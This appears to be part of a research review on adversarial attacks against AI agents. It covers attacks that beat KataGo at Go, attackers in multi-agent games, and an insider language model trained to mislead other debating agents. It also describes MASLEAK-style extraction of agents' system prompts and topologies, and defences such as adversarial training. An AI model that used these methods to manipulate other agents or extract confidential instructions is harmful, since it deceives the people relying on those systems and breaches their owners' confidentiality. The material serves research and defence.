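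The first attack gets KataGo to pass too early. The attacker secures one corner and scatters stones elsewhere. KataGo evaluates itself as far ahead and passes, the attacker passes too, and the game ends. Under the computer scoring rules KataGo was using, it gets no points for areas that still contain the attacker's stray stones, so it loses. In 250 test games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move. An early report of this work, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), gave win rates above 99% against KataGo without search and above 50% against KataGo with enough search to be nearly superhuman.

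Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass while the outcome was still open. The passing attacker lost every game against the patched program. They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and this attacker found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until one move before the capture.

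KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it considers before each move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level with more than about 128 visits. The table shows the ring attacker's results.

| Victim | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo | No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
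| Original KataGo | 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public Go server. Its wins against KataGo therefore come from a specific weakness that KataGo has despite its superhuman skill.

The two attacks differed greatly in cost. The next table compares them with KataGo's own training, which used about 57 million games.

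| Attack | Games played in training | Share of KataGo's games | Share of KataGo's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | 92,000 | 0.2% | 0.13% |
| Ring | 1.01 million | 1.8% | 14% |

The ring attack used a much larger share of KataGo's computation than of its games because KataGo searched deeply in the later stages of the attacker's training, up to 131,072 visits per move, and the attacker had to supply the computation for that search. An earlier version of the attacker had already reached a 94% win rate at 4,096 visits with 7.6% of KataGo's computation. Anyone with a copy of the program and enough hardware can play a million games, but this would be far harder against an online service that limits the number of games or charges for each one.

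### The value of simulating the victim's search

Wang and colleagues have the attacker query KataGo's network whenever its search reaches a position where KataGo is to move. A Go program normally plans by assuming that its opponent chooses moves as it would itself, but the attacker and KataGo play too differently for that assumption to hold. In the faster version of the method, the attacker samples a move directly from the network, as if KataGo did no searching. In the slower version, it runs KataGo's whole search at each such position, which multiplies the computation needed for the attacker's planning by the number of visits KataGo uses.

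The more accurate prediction of KataGo's moves took more compute, but it greatly helped the passing attacker, which had trained only against KataGo without search. When KataGo used eight visits per move, the attacker won 15% of games with the less accurate prediction and 88% with the more accurate one. Searching more deeply with the less accurate prediction did not help. At 16 visits, even the more accurate prediction could not make the attacker's trick work reliably, and the attacker won only 8% of games.

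Accurate prediction helped an early version of the ring attacker but made no difference to the final version in tests of up to 128 visits. The final version had little to gain because it already won so often with a prediction that took less compute. A better method partly made up for less accurate information, as it did in the debates over harmful requests.

The attacker lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits per move, and an expert found that it had been winning five of them before making a mistake. Wang and colleagues replayed those five positions with different amounts of simulated search. Ten simulated visits were enough to find the right move in two positions, 100 in three, and 100,000 in all five. A rough simulation can therefore correct some mistakes with a small fraction of the computation a full one needs. One common mistake was to delay capturing the ring. The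 attacker played as if KataGo would not respond to the threat, which would have been true without search, and KataGo used the extra move to escape.

### When the victim changes

An attack learned through play is closely fitted to the program the attacker practised on. Late in its training, the passing attacker beat the latest KataGo nearly every time but beat an older version only about 22% of the time.

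From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. The attacker then trained further against hardened versions, using about half as much computation as in its original training. It then won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still with a form of ring attack.

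In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran a second test by building a Go program with a different kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might explain its trouble with large rings. The new program used a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and learned only from its own games. The table compares attacks carried over from KataGo with attacks trained further against the new program, with the number of visits in brackets.

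| Victim | Attack carried over | After training against the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened KataGo, May 2023 | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| Transformer program | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |
| Leela Zero | 6.1% (40,000) | Not tested |
| ELF OpenGo | 3.5% (80,000) | Not tested |

In the first two rows, playing the victim raised the win rate by 47 and 76 percentage points. The retrained attackers also faced much deeper search, which usually makes a Go program harder to beat, so the true gains are probably larger. These are among the clearest measurements of the value of access to the actual victim, because the method stayed the same and the attacker started from an attack that already worked elsewhere. However, the extra training required computation as well as access, and an attacker might have used the same computation to find a more general attack.

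The few wins without retraining are still remarkable, given how weak the attacker is at ordinary Go. They are also evidence about why different models share weaknesses. The transformer program used neither KataGo's network design nor its games, yet it had the same trouble with rings. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely common cause. A program that practises only against itself may never meet the positions that would expose its error.

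Humans transferred the attack to other programs far better than the trained agent did. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 against the top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without access to its network and without many practice games. The expert also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when both programs used 100,000 visits per move. Wang and colleagues note that the trained agent still predicts KataGo's moves when it plays another program, so its predictions are often wrong. A human who understands the ring attack can adapt it to the opponent's moves.

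Tseng and colleagues also tested the hardened versions of KataGo released after May 2023. A ring attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. Another attacker learned a new attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions prevents it from recovering. It won 91% of games at 512 visits after using 6% of the victim's computation. The developers added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training, but a newly trained ring attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

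The researchers then ran their own arms race, training a victim and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. Each new victim quickly learned to beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. The ninth attacker still won 42% of games against the ninth victim at 65,536 visits, after using about a quarter as much computation as that victim.

A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the ninth victim's computation and without playing any of the intermediate victims, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The ninth attacker may have been better against deep search because it had played every earlier version, but it also trained for much longer, so the two results don't establish the cause.

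In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the victim to resist known ones. All the high win rates above were against victims that stayed frozen for as long as the attacker needed. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a victim that keeps updating while the attacker is still learning might be harder to beat.

### Attackers with a limited view

An attacker among drones or cars may see only part of what is happening, whereas a Go player sees the whole board. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studied attackers with partial views in a chase game. The victims are a team of predators, and the attacker controls one or more faster prey that try to avoid them. To limit the attacker's view, the researchers hid each predator at random with a fixed probability, hid predators beyond a certain distance, or placed a forest on the map that concealed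 the agents inside it.

Limited visibility makes learning harder because the same action may work well when three predators are visible and badly when only one is. SUB-PLAY divides the problem by the number of victims in view. Against three predators, the attacker trains four policies, one each for when it sees none, one, two or all three, and switches between them during the game. Some of these situations are rare, so the method also shares experience between similar situations.

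The predators' performance, which combines how often they caught the prey and how often they collided with it, fell to 52%, 56% and 59% of its normal level under the three limits. The normal level was measured against prey that move in a straight line at constant speed and change direction after collisions, which is an undemanding comparison. Ma and colleagues calculate that SUB-PLAY's reductions in this measure were 27% to 50% larger than those of the standard method, which trains a single policy against frozen victims.

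The attack weakened surprisingly little when the attacker could no longer see the victims. The table shows the share of games in which the predators caught the prey, so lower figures are better for the attacker. The columns are for two learning algorithms, one that trains each agent separately and one that trains teammates together.

| Chance that each predator is hidden | Trained separately | Trained together |
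|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |
| 25% | 40.1% | 57.9% |
| 50% | 47.7% | 58.3% |
| 75% | 50.2% | 59.1% |
| 100% | 54.3% | 63.8% |

An attacker that never saw the predators did almost as well as one that always saw them, and hiding a quarter of the sightings even improved the attack. Ma and colleagues suggest that a slightly restricted view simplifies the attacker's input. The blind attacker had still learned about these victims by training against them, with rewards that depended on how it fared. The game also suits a blind strategy, because the prey are faster than the predators and learned to run to the edge of the map and stay there. Not seeing the victim would presumably do much more harm to an attack that depends on reacting to it, such as surrounding a ring in Go.

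The attacker may also control one member of the victims' own team, as in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023). The attacker cannot choose which agent it controls, and it doesn't know the other agents' weights or rewards. During training, it sees the full state of the game and receives its own reward, but during the attack it must rely on what its own agent observes.

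Such an attacker has to influence several agents that also influence one another. One possible goal is to maximise the mutual information between the attacker's action a and a teammate's next action b, given the state s and the teammates' current actions c:

I(a; b | s, c) = H(b | s, c) − H(b | s, c, a)

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable an action is. The attacker can raise the whole quantity without influencing anyone, by adjusting its own behaviour to match what its teammates are about to do. Its action then predicts theirs, and the second term shrinks. Li and colleagues therefore drop the second term and estimate the first with a network that learns to predict the victims' actions from observed play.

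Influence alone might push the victims towards harmless actions, so a second learning agent works out which action by each victim would most harm the team. The attacker then tries to steer the victims towards those actions. Li and colleagues used the method successfully in the strategy game StarCraft II, on simulated robots and on a group of real robots. For the real robots, they trained the attacker in simulation and then froze it, so it did not have to train against the physical victims. This approach doesn't require access to the victims' weights, but it does require a simulation in which they behave as they do in reality.

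Both of these attackers take part in the victims' task, but the attacker in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* is a bystander that belongs to neither side, such as an unrelated car on the same road. It earns a reward for visible signs of failure, namely damage to the victims and delay to their task, because it does not know the victims' rewards and so cannot aim to reduce them directly. Since it sees only part of the scene, a network with a memory of past observations estimates the attacker's reward at each step.

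On four StarCraft II maps, the bystander reduced the victims' win rate by 87% to 96%. In simulated driving, it reduced their success by 80% on a highway and 40% at an intersection. On one StarCraft map with eight soldiers per side, the average reduction was 80% with the new estimate of the bystander's reward and 20% with a conventional reward. With two adversarial agents on that map, training took 2 million games instead of 18 million. On another map, both rewards gave a 90% reduction.

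A bystander might succeed by misleading the victims or just by getting in their way, and the reward for delay encourages both. An attacker can block a lane with a car while knowing very little about the driver behind it. Hiding the bystander from the victims, as Gleave and colleagues did with their blocker, would help to distinguish misleading from blocking.

### What a view inside the victim adds

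An attacker with the victim's weights can skip much of this trial and error if it is able to alter the victim's input directly. The 2017 study *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* made small changes to the screen images that game-playing agents receive in Atari video games. If x is the image and J measures how far the agent departs from its preferred action, the altered image is:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇_x J)

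The gradient ∇_x J gives the direction to change each pixel, and ε keeps the change small. When the attacker lacked the victim's network, it trained a substitute on the same game and used the substitute's gradients. The resulting changes still harmed the victim, but they were weaker when the attacker knew less about it. Knowing the weights raised the final success rate here because the attacker could not make up for missing knowledge by playing against the victim.

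Attackers can combine what they learn by playing against a victim with access to its gradients. In their review of earlier work, Li and colleagues describe a two-step attack on cooperating agents. The attacker first learns through play which action by one agent would hurt its team most, then uses that agent's gradients to find a change in its observations that makes it take that action.

Many trained agents communicate in vectors of numbers, and the same calculation works on their messages. The attacker replaces the image x with the message and computes how each number in it affects the receiver's choice. This requires the receiver's weights and control over the channel. An attacker without the weights can learn which messages are harmful by trying different ones and observing the results. Neither approach works on teams that don't communicate, and Li and colleagues point out that many standard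 training methods produce such teams.

An attacker who can only act in the game cannot use gradients as directly, because the victim's input depends on how the game unfolds. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) investigated whether seeing inside the victim's network still helps such an attacker. Their attacker trains by playing, like the others, but at every step it also receives information from the victim's network as input.

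The main test was a simulated football match in which each agent controlled a team of 11. The researchers trained 20 victims for 50 million time steps each and then trained four kinds of attacker against them, also for 50 million steps. One saw only the game. The second also saw the probabilities the victim assigned to its 19 possible actions and the victim's estimate of how well it was doing. The third saw the activations in the last layer of the victim's network, from which the network calculates those probabilities and that estimate, and the fourth saw all of this information.

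All three attackers with inside information learned faster and finished with a better average score than the one without it. The two that saw activations did best, and after 5 million steps they scored as well as the ordinary attacker did after 50 million. All three differences in final score were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.006 for the second attacker and 0.00002 or less for the other two. Casper and colleagues report net points per game, so their results don't give a success rate.

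The design of the game suggests that access to the victim's internals does not raise the limit on what an attacker can achieve, despite the higher final score. Both players see the same state s, and the victim's activations m(s) depend only on s and the victim's fixed weights. An attacker that uses the activations therefore follows a policy f(s, m(s)) that is a function of s alone. An attacker without access could in principle learn the same function with a large enough network and enough play. The activations save the attacker from learning how the victim processes the state, and they still made a difference at 50 million steps, which is as long as the victim's entire training.

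Access to the victim's internals can raise the limit if the victim knows something the attacker can't see. In Simple Push, one player knows which landmark is the real target. An opponent that could read this player's activations might learn the target immediately, while no amount of practice would reveal it before the player started to move. An attacker could gain the same kind of advantage by reading a victim's memory of earlier events or a private message from the victim's teammate. None of the experiments described here tests this case.

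In Go, the ring attacker won 97% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits without seeing its weights, so full access could have raised its win rate by at most 3 percentage points. Access might have greatly reduced the million games of practice, though. Attackers won only around half of their games against hardened versions with deep search, so inside information could have raised the success rate there too, at least within the same amount of training.

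Casper and colleagues also tested GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. The attacker tried to make it continue ordinary text with toxic language. After GPT-2 generated ten tokens, the attacker added a vector to its internal activations for those tokens, and GPT-2 generated 15 more. A separate classifier scored the result for toxicity, and the attacker learned from the scores. The better-informed attacker saw GPT-2's activations as well as the text, while the "black-box" attacker saw only the text.

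The researchers trained nine attackers of each kind for 150,000 steps. The informed attackers were clearly ahead at 90,000 steps (p = 0.002), but by the end the two groups performed about equally well. One would expect this if knowing the victim's internals mainly reduces the training an attacker needs. The result is weak evidence about real outsiders, though, because both kinds of attacker could change GPT-2's activations, which already requires deep access to the model.

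Needing less play matters most to an attacker whose access to the victim is limited. In the football game, an attacker without the activations could make up only part of the difference by playing more, and this took ten times as many time steps. An attacker limited to 5 million steps could not have done this. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage for defenders, since a developer always has the internals of its own model and can restrict how often outsiders interact with it. The developer loses this advantage once it publishes the weights, because an attacker can then read the activations and play as many games as its hardware allows.

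## Learning to predict the other agents from their transcripts

An attacker who learns by playing against a victim needs many games, but fewer if the attacker can see the victim's activations. The attacker can also reduce the number of games by training a model on records of the victim's past behaviour to predict what the victim will do next. This doesn't require access to the victim's weights.

### Imitating an opponent in a game

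*Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2023) added such a predictor to the attack on simulated robots. A second network, the imitator, trains alongside the attacker's agent on the same games. It learns to produce moves that another network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from the victim's real ones. At each step, the attacker's agent receives the state s and the imitator's forecast b̂ of the victim's next move, so its policy becomes π(a | s, b̂). The imitator has few records to copy early in training, so the best version also trains it to reduce the attacker's reward.

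The table shows how often each attacker won over 1,000 games against the same fixed victims. The basic attack is the method of Gleave and colleagues. The 2021 method also rewards the attacker for lowering the victim's score, and the last column shows the results of adding the imitator to that reward.

| Game | Ordinary opponent | Basic attack | 2021 method | With imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty shootout | 28% | 48% | 80% | 89% |
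| Blocking a runner | 38% | 56% | 68% | 67% |
| Humanoid sumo | 7% | 22% | 36% | 72% |
| Four-legged sumo | 39% | 10% | 2% | 3% |

The difference between the last two columns is mostly the effect of prediction. Prediction doubled the win rate in humanoid sumo, helped somewhat in the shootout and made no real difference in the other two games. In four-legged sumo, the basic attack mostly lost, while the 2021 method and the version with an imitator mostly drew. The results also depend on details of training, since Gleave and colleagues' best attacker won 86% of its games against the runner, while the version Bui and colleagues trained won 56%.

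The imitator sees only the games that the attacker plays anyway, so it provides no new information about the victim, but it saves the attacker's agent from working out the victim's habits from wins and losses. When Bui and colleagues hid the victim from the trained attackers in humanoid sumo, the 2021 attacker's win rate fell from 36% to 1%, while the attacker with an imitator still won 66%. The imitator presumably still saw the victim, so its forecasts may have revealed where the victim was. *Mimicking To Dominate* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, trains imitators to predict opponents' next moves from a partial view of the game, without seeing the moves opponents have made.

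In *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper (2021) studied an attacker that has recordings of the victim but can rarely or never play against it. For example, experimenting on a driverless car is expensive, but recordings of it in ordinary traffic may be plentiful. The attacker trains an imitator on the recordings, learns to beat the imitator, and then faces the real victim. An imitator that only copies recorded moves will eventually make a mistake, reach a situation that the recordings don't cover, and play badly from then on. Casper therefore based a quarter of the imitator's reward on success at the game itself.

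In simulated football, the imitator's most likely move matched the victim's 67% of the time. Attackers that trained for 10 million steps against imitators started well against the real victims, which they had never played. But Casper trained only two attackers of each kind, and the victims were weak. Attackers trained directly against one victim also did about as well against the other, so practice against any opponent might have helped as much as practice against an imitator. Pretraining some attackers against an unrelated opponent would have tested this.

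*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to single robots. Its attacker uses recordings of safe behaviour to infer which limits the robot must respect. It then trains a stand-in controller and uses it to find changes to the robot's observations that would make the robot break those limits. The attacker does not query the victim while learning.

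### An insider that trains in a simulated debate

Ju and colleagues use transcripts in a similar way to attack groups of language models. The insider in their four-agent debates has transcripts of earlier debates and knows the topology and the other agents' system prompts, but not their weights.

From the transcripts, the attacker trains a world model, which predicts how the other agents will respond. Let h be an agent's context in some round, m the message it wrote and y the answer it gave. The world model W has adjustable weights θ, and training maximises the average log-probability of the recorded responses:

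max_θ E[log W_θ(m, y | h)]

The world model is a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained to imitate agents that run the larger Qwen3.5-9B. Its training data contained 138,336 responses from 11,528 debates. In some debates, the fourth agent was a simpler attacker, a model instructed to mislead the others. The transcripts therefore included the agents' responses to deliberately misleading arguments, which an attacker with records of only honest debates would lack.

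An agent's response depends only on its context, so the attacker can simulate a whole debate by having the world model play each of the other agents in turn. M-Spoiler also rehearses debates, but its simulated partner is a copy of the known model with a hand-written instruction to be stubborn. Ju and colleagues' insider, which runs Qwen3-4B, uses the world model in four stages:

1. **Pre-training.** The insider writes several arguments for situations from the transcripts. The world model predicts how far each would move the other agents towards the insider's wrong answer, and the insider trains to prefer the arguments with higher scores.
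2. **Reinforcement learning.** The insider takes part in 6,400 simulated debates. It earns a reward of 1 if the majority chooses its answer and −1 if the majority is correct, with smaller rewards for progress along the way.
3. **Refinement.** The insider takes part in 2,882 debates with the real agents. It writes eight arguments at each turn, and the training from the first stage is repeated on these new situations.
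4. **Planning.** During the attack, the insider again writes eight arguments at each turn and sends the one that the world model expects to be most persuasive.

World models can also reduce the number of queries an attacker needs in other settings. *SEBA* (2025) describes an attack on agents that choose actions from images, in which a learned world model generates some of the attacker's training experience.

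### How closely the simulation matches the real agents

Language models sample their responses, so the real agent may give different answers in the same context. Ju and colleagues therefore compared the world model with a second sample from the real agent. The table shows how often each predictor matched the recorded answer, first across all turns after the opening round and then only on turns where the agent changed its answer.

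| Predictor | All turns | Turns where the agent changed its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer from the previous round | 76.3% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B without training on transcripts | 79.0% | 57.4% |
| World model | 82.7% | 65.5% |
| Real agent, sampled again | 84.7% | 67.6% |

With the opening round included, the figures are 74.7% for the world model and 78.1% for the real agent. An attacker with the weights could use the real model as its simulator, but by this measure its predictions would be only two to three percentage points better. It could also compute the real model's gradients, which this kind of world model does not provide.

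The untrained model also predicted fairly well, so not all of the accuracy comes from the transcripts. It had the agents' system prompts and belongs to the same model family as the agents. Ju and colleagues do not say that the insider knows the agents' model family, but all of their world models that write full replies were Qwen models. An attacker who started with a model from a different family might need more transcripts or predict less accurately.

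A simulation can also drift from reality over several rounds, because each prediction becomes part of the context for the next. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found that language models' errors build up this way, especially when the models must also predict what other participants do. The effect was small in the debates, which are short. The world model predicted the final answer 77.7% of the time when it simulated a debate from the first round, compared with 80.6% for the real agents.

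Models trained on logs also misjudge actions that nobody took in the log, according to the same paper. When the researchers changed an agent's action in ways that had no effect on the next state, fine-tuned models that saw only that agent's action still predicted a change more than half the time. An insider that invents new arguments could run into this problem. However, Ju and colleagues' world model remained accurate in debates with a trained insider, at 81.6% compared with 84.1% for the real agent.

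### Predicting agents without their profiles

Ju and colleagues also tested how much the insider's knowledge of the system prompts matters in a simpler task. Three agents start at different positions on a line from 0 to 20 and try to gather at one position within ten rounds, while the insider tries to keep them apart. One agent has instructions to be stubborn, one suggestible and one neutral. The insider reduced the share of games ending in consensus from 45.8% to 14.0%.

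The researchers trained one world model with these profiles and another that had to infer them from play, using 4,000 games for each. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted an agent's next move.

| Round | Profiles known | Profiles withheld |
|---|---|---|
| First | 59% | 29% |
| Second | 69% | 66% |
| Fourth onwards | 72% | 71% |

Before the first move, the second model has no behaviour to infer a profile from. After one round it predicts almost as well as the first model, because an agent that barely moves is probably the stubborn one. However, the training games must vary which seat each profile has. A third model was trained on games in which each profile always had the same seat, and it memorised the seats. Its accuracy fell from 68% to 57% when the researchers shuffled them.

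This experiment measured prediction, not the success of an attack. In full simulated games against an insider that chose positions at random, the agents simulated by the model without profiles reached consensus in 54% of games, compared with 41% for the real agents. An insider trained in this simulation would practise on agents that are harder to keep from reaching consensus than the real ones.

In the debates, Ju and colleagues tested the attack by rewording the rules in the agents' prompts after the insider had finished training. The attack kept 89% of its effect with one rewording and 94% with the other.

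### How much prediction adds to the attack

Without an attack, 68.9% of the three agents' final answers were correct. The insider reduced this to 25.4%, compared with 42.8% for the strongest earlier attack, the persuader by Bozdag and co-authors. Every attacker faced the same group, but a less compliant group might have resisted better, because one of the three agents was instructed to be extremely suggestible and the insider needed to persuade only two.

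The next table shows the agents' accuracy after each stage of the insider's training, with and without planning.

| Insider's training so far | Without planning | With planning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 55.2% |
| Pre-training | 57.1% | Not reported |
| Reinforcement learning in simulation | 45.4% | 34.6% |
| Refinement | 31.9% | 25.4% |

The insider does not meet the real agents until the refinement stage, so the third row indicates what an attacker could achieve with transcripts alone. The agents' accuracy in that row is 34.6%, already well below the 42.8% under the earlier attack. Refinement lowers it by another 9 points, but contact with the real agents may not be the reason, because they supply the situations at this stage while the world model still ranks the arguments. Ju and colleagues did not test whether refinement on simulated debates would work as well.

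Planning shows more directly how much prediction helps, because the attacker's persuasive skill stays the same and only its choice of message improves. Ju and colleagues also gave their world model to the Bozdag persuader. Accuracy fell to 46.4% when that persuader wrote one short message per turn, and to 37.7% when it could write eight and send the one the world model ranked highest.

The attack's success also depends on the quality of the predictions. For the fully trained insider, planning with the world model reduced accuracy from 31.9% to 25.4%. Planning with a simpler predictor, which tracks each agent's belief in each answer but does not write replies, reduced it only to 30.9%.

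In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) had already trained a persuader with a module that predicts how much a listener agrees with possible objections. In Ju and colleagues' debates, this persuader reduced accuracy only to 60.1%. Han and colleagues designed it to persuade one listener, and it had no records of the agents in those debates.

The margin over the Bozdag persuader partly reflects the choice of questions. Ju and colleagues' insider trained on questions from the same exam collection as the test, while the Bozdag persuader trained on questions about common misconceptions. On 50 new misconception questions, when both attackers used planning, the agents' accuracy was 20.4% against the Bozdag persuader and 18.9% against the insider, a difference too small to support a conclusion. On medical questions, which neither had trained on, the insider did better by 11 points.

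### How many records the attacker needs

Ju and colleagues estimate that their attack needs about 3,000 recorded debates and about 3,000 live ones, while the Bozdag persuader trained on about 52,000 live interactions. A world model trained on 3,000 debates predicted the agents' next answers 82.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for one trained on all 11,528. Planning with the first model instead of the second weakened the attack by only 0.3 points. However, the researchers changed the model only for planning, after the insider had already trained in a simulation built from all 11,528 debates, so they did not test the whole attack with 3,000 recordings.

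The size of the world model had a larger effect. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on the same 3,000 debates, predicted 77.8% of answers and lost about two-thirds of the benefit of planning.

An attacker may need even fewer records of its target if it has many records of other agents. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) predicted how unfamiliar agents would behave in bargaining and price negotiations. The predictor had up to 16 of the unfamiliar agent's past games and more than 60,000 games between 13 other language-model agents. It had no access to the agent's model, prompts or code.

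Shapira and colleagues tested the method on 91 agents that students had built for a competition. It predicted the agents' decisions better than a large language model that read the same past games. All 91 agents used versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the differences between them came from their prompts and surrounding software. The study did not involve an attack, and deciding whether to accept an offer is much simpler than deciding how to respond to an argument.

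### Other models and other positions in the group

The world model describes one group, so the insider could fail against agents that run a different model. Ju and colleagues tested this in the game where agents try to gather at one position. The table shows how often the agents reached consensus. The middle column is for an insider that had learned from recorded examples of disruptive play but had not yet practised in the simulation.

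| Model running the agents | No attack | Before practice in simulation | After practice in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (simulated in training) | 45.8% | 32.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.5% | 44.0% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.6% | 41.3% | 26.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 92.1% | 50.2% | 28.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 93.6% | 54.0% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 56.3% | 52.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.1% | 75.1% | 75.3% |

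Practice against simulated Qwen3.5-9B agents helped more against Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small than against Qwen3.5-9B itself, so the insider had evidently learned some tactics that work on several models. But practice added nothing against Gemma 3 12B and less than 4 points against Qwen2.5-14B, where a model that was only told to disrupt the group did slightly better. Whether two models belong to the same family therefore does not reliably predict whether the benefit of practice transfers between them.

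Ju and colleagues did not train a new world model for any of these agents, so the results don't show how much an attacker would gain from records of the right model. They tested the debate insider on other sets of questions, but not against other models.

The attack's success also depends on the insider's position in the group. In groups with five other agents, the insider reduced consensus from 38.4% to 17.7% when all agents could message each other, and from 24.1% to 1.8% when it was at the centre of a star and all messages passed through it. The attack failed when only one agent could receive the insider's messages. With the insider at the edge of a star and a stubborn agent at the centre, consensus rose from 80.4% to 88.1%. With the insider at the end of a chain, consensus rose from 2.6% to 4.2%, but this result is uninformative because the agents almost never agreed there anyway. The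 insider had practised only in a fully connected group of four, and one that had practised at the edge might have learned to influence the group through its single contact.

### Training the agents to resist

Ju and colleagues tested three defences that filter the messages each agent reads. Under attack, the agents' accuracy was between 32.3% and 46.1% with these filters, compared with 25.4% without them.

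Adversarial training worked far better. The researchers collected situations in which an earlier version of the insider had attacked the agents, and they sampled several replies to each. They then trained the agents' model to prefer replies that agreed with the answer the same agent had given at the same point in a debate without an attack. Accuracy under attack rose to 68.8%, and accuracy without an attack rose slightly, to 71.3%. The agents also resisted the Bozdag persuader, which their training had not included, with 68.1% accuracy.

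The researchers did not retrain the insider against the hardened agents. In the robot games, Gleave and colleagues found that a victim could learn to resist a particular attacker, but repeating the attack produced a new attacker that beat it. Retraining the agents does make the attacker's world model out of date, so the attacker would probably have to collect new transcripts before trying again. Developers can make that harder by restricting who can read the transcripts. Casper recommends limiting access even to records of ordinary behaviour, because an attacker can learn to imitate an agent without seeing it under attack.

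## Finding out which agents are in a system and how they are connected

An insider that learns from debate transcripts already knows how the agents are connected and what instructions the others have. An outsider starts without either, but a deployed system can reveal both in its answers. An attacker can therefore learn more about the system during an attack, even if the developer has published nothing about it.

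Commercial systems usually accept input only at the first agent and show users only what the last agent writes. An attacker who doesn't control any of the agents can therefore learn about the ones in between only if the other agents pass that information along and it appears in the final answer.

### Which model runs an agent

An attacker gains most from identifying an agent's model if the weights are public. Fingerprinting tools such as LLMmap try to identify a model from its answers to a chosen set of questions. In a multi-agent system, the last agent writes the final answer, so the attacker would need to get text from each of the other agents before fingerprinting them.

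In *CIA*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that an outsider can get this text by sending queries that cause the final answer to include what the intermediate agents wrote. They recovered between 87% and 96% of those agents' outputs, mostly close to word for word. They used the text to work out which agents exchange messages, but an attacker could also run a fingerprinting tool on it.

Such a tool would have to distinguish a model's style from a role's style. In *Web Weaver*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that correctly identified which agent had written a message about 88% to 98% of the time. All the agents in each system ran the same model, so the classifier must have relied on differences in their roles and tasks. These differences could cause errors in a tool that attributes style to the model.

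The extraction methods below recover instructions, tools and links between agents but do not try to identify the model, so an attacker who used them would still count as having zero information under Liu and colleagues' scheme.

### Extracting roles and instructions

*IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MASLEAK, a method for copying a system's design. The attacker knows only what the system is for, such as writing software. The attacker sends queries that ask an agent about its configuration and get it to pass both the request and its answer to the next agent, much as a computer worm copies itself from machine to machine.

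An agent's instructions reach the attacker only if the request gets to that agent, the agent reveals them, and the later agents keep them in what they pass on. The probability of success is therefore a product:

P(extract) = P(reach) × P(leak) × P(retain)

If each step works 90% of the time, the attacker gets the instructions 73% of the time. Extraction methods for single models address only the second step, and they did much worse when Wang and colleagues adapted them to groups.

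The main test of MASLEAK used 810 artificial systems of three to six agents, designed for tasks in software, finance and medicine and run on four language models. MASLEAK nearly always found the right number of agents. Its reconstructed topologies scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 means identical to the real topology. On average, it recovered the exact wording of prompts and instructions more than 60% of the time. Tools were harder to identify because agents sometimes named tools they did not have. To filter these out, the attacker asks several times and keeps the parts of the answers that match.

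When MASLEAK failed, it usually returned nothing useful. On GPT-4o, the system prompts it recovered had an average similarity in meaning of 0.85 to the real ones, or 0.99 excluding failed attempts. GPT-4o leaked more than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, probably because it followed the attacker's instructions more closely.

Extracted instructions are most useful to an attacker who gets one chance to attack and cannot watch the agents first. In Ju and colleagues' gathering game, knowing the instructions helped predict the agents' first moves but made little difference after that.

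### Working out who talks to whom

The attacker in Liang, Yin and colleagues' *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) also starts with no knowledge of the system. Over several rounds, it uses the public interface to ask what roles the agents have and which agents send work to which. A language model then merges the answers, settles contradictions by taking the majority answer, and fills in obvious gaps.

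Liang and colleagues score the resulting map with F1, a measure that penalises both missing items and invented ones. If a system has E links and the attacker lists L links, of which M are real, then:

F1 = 2M / (E + L)

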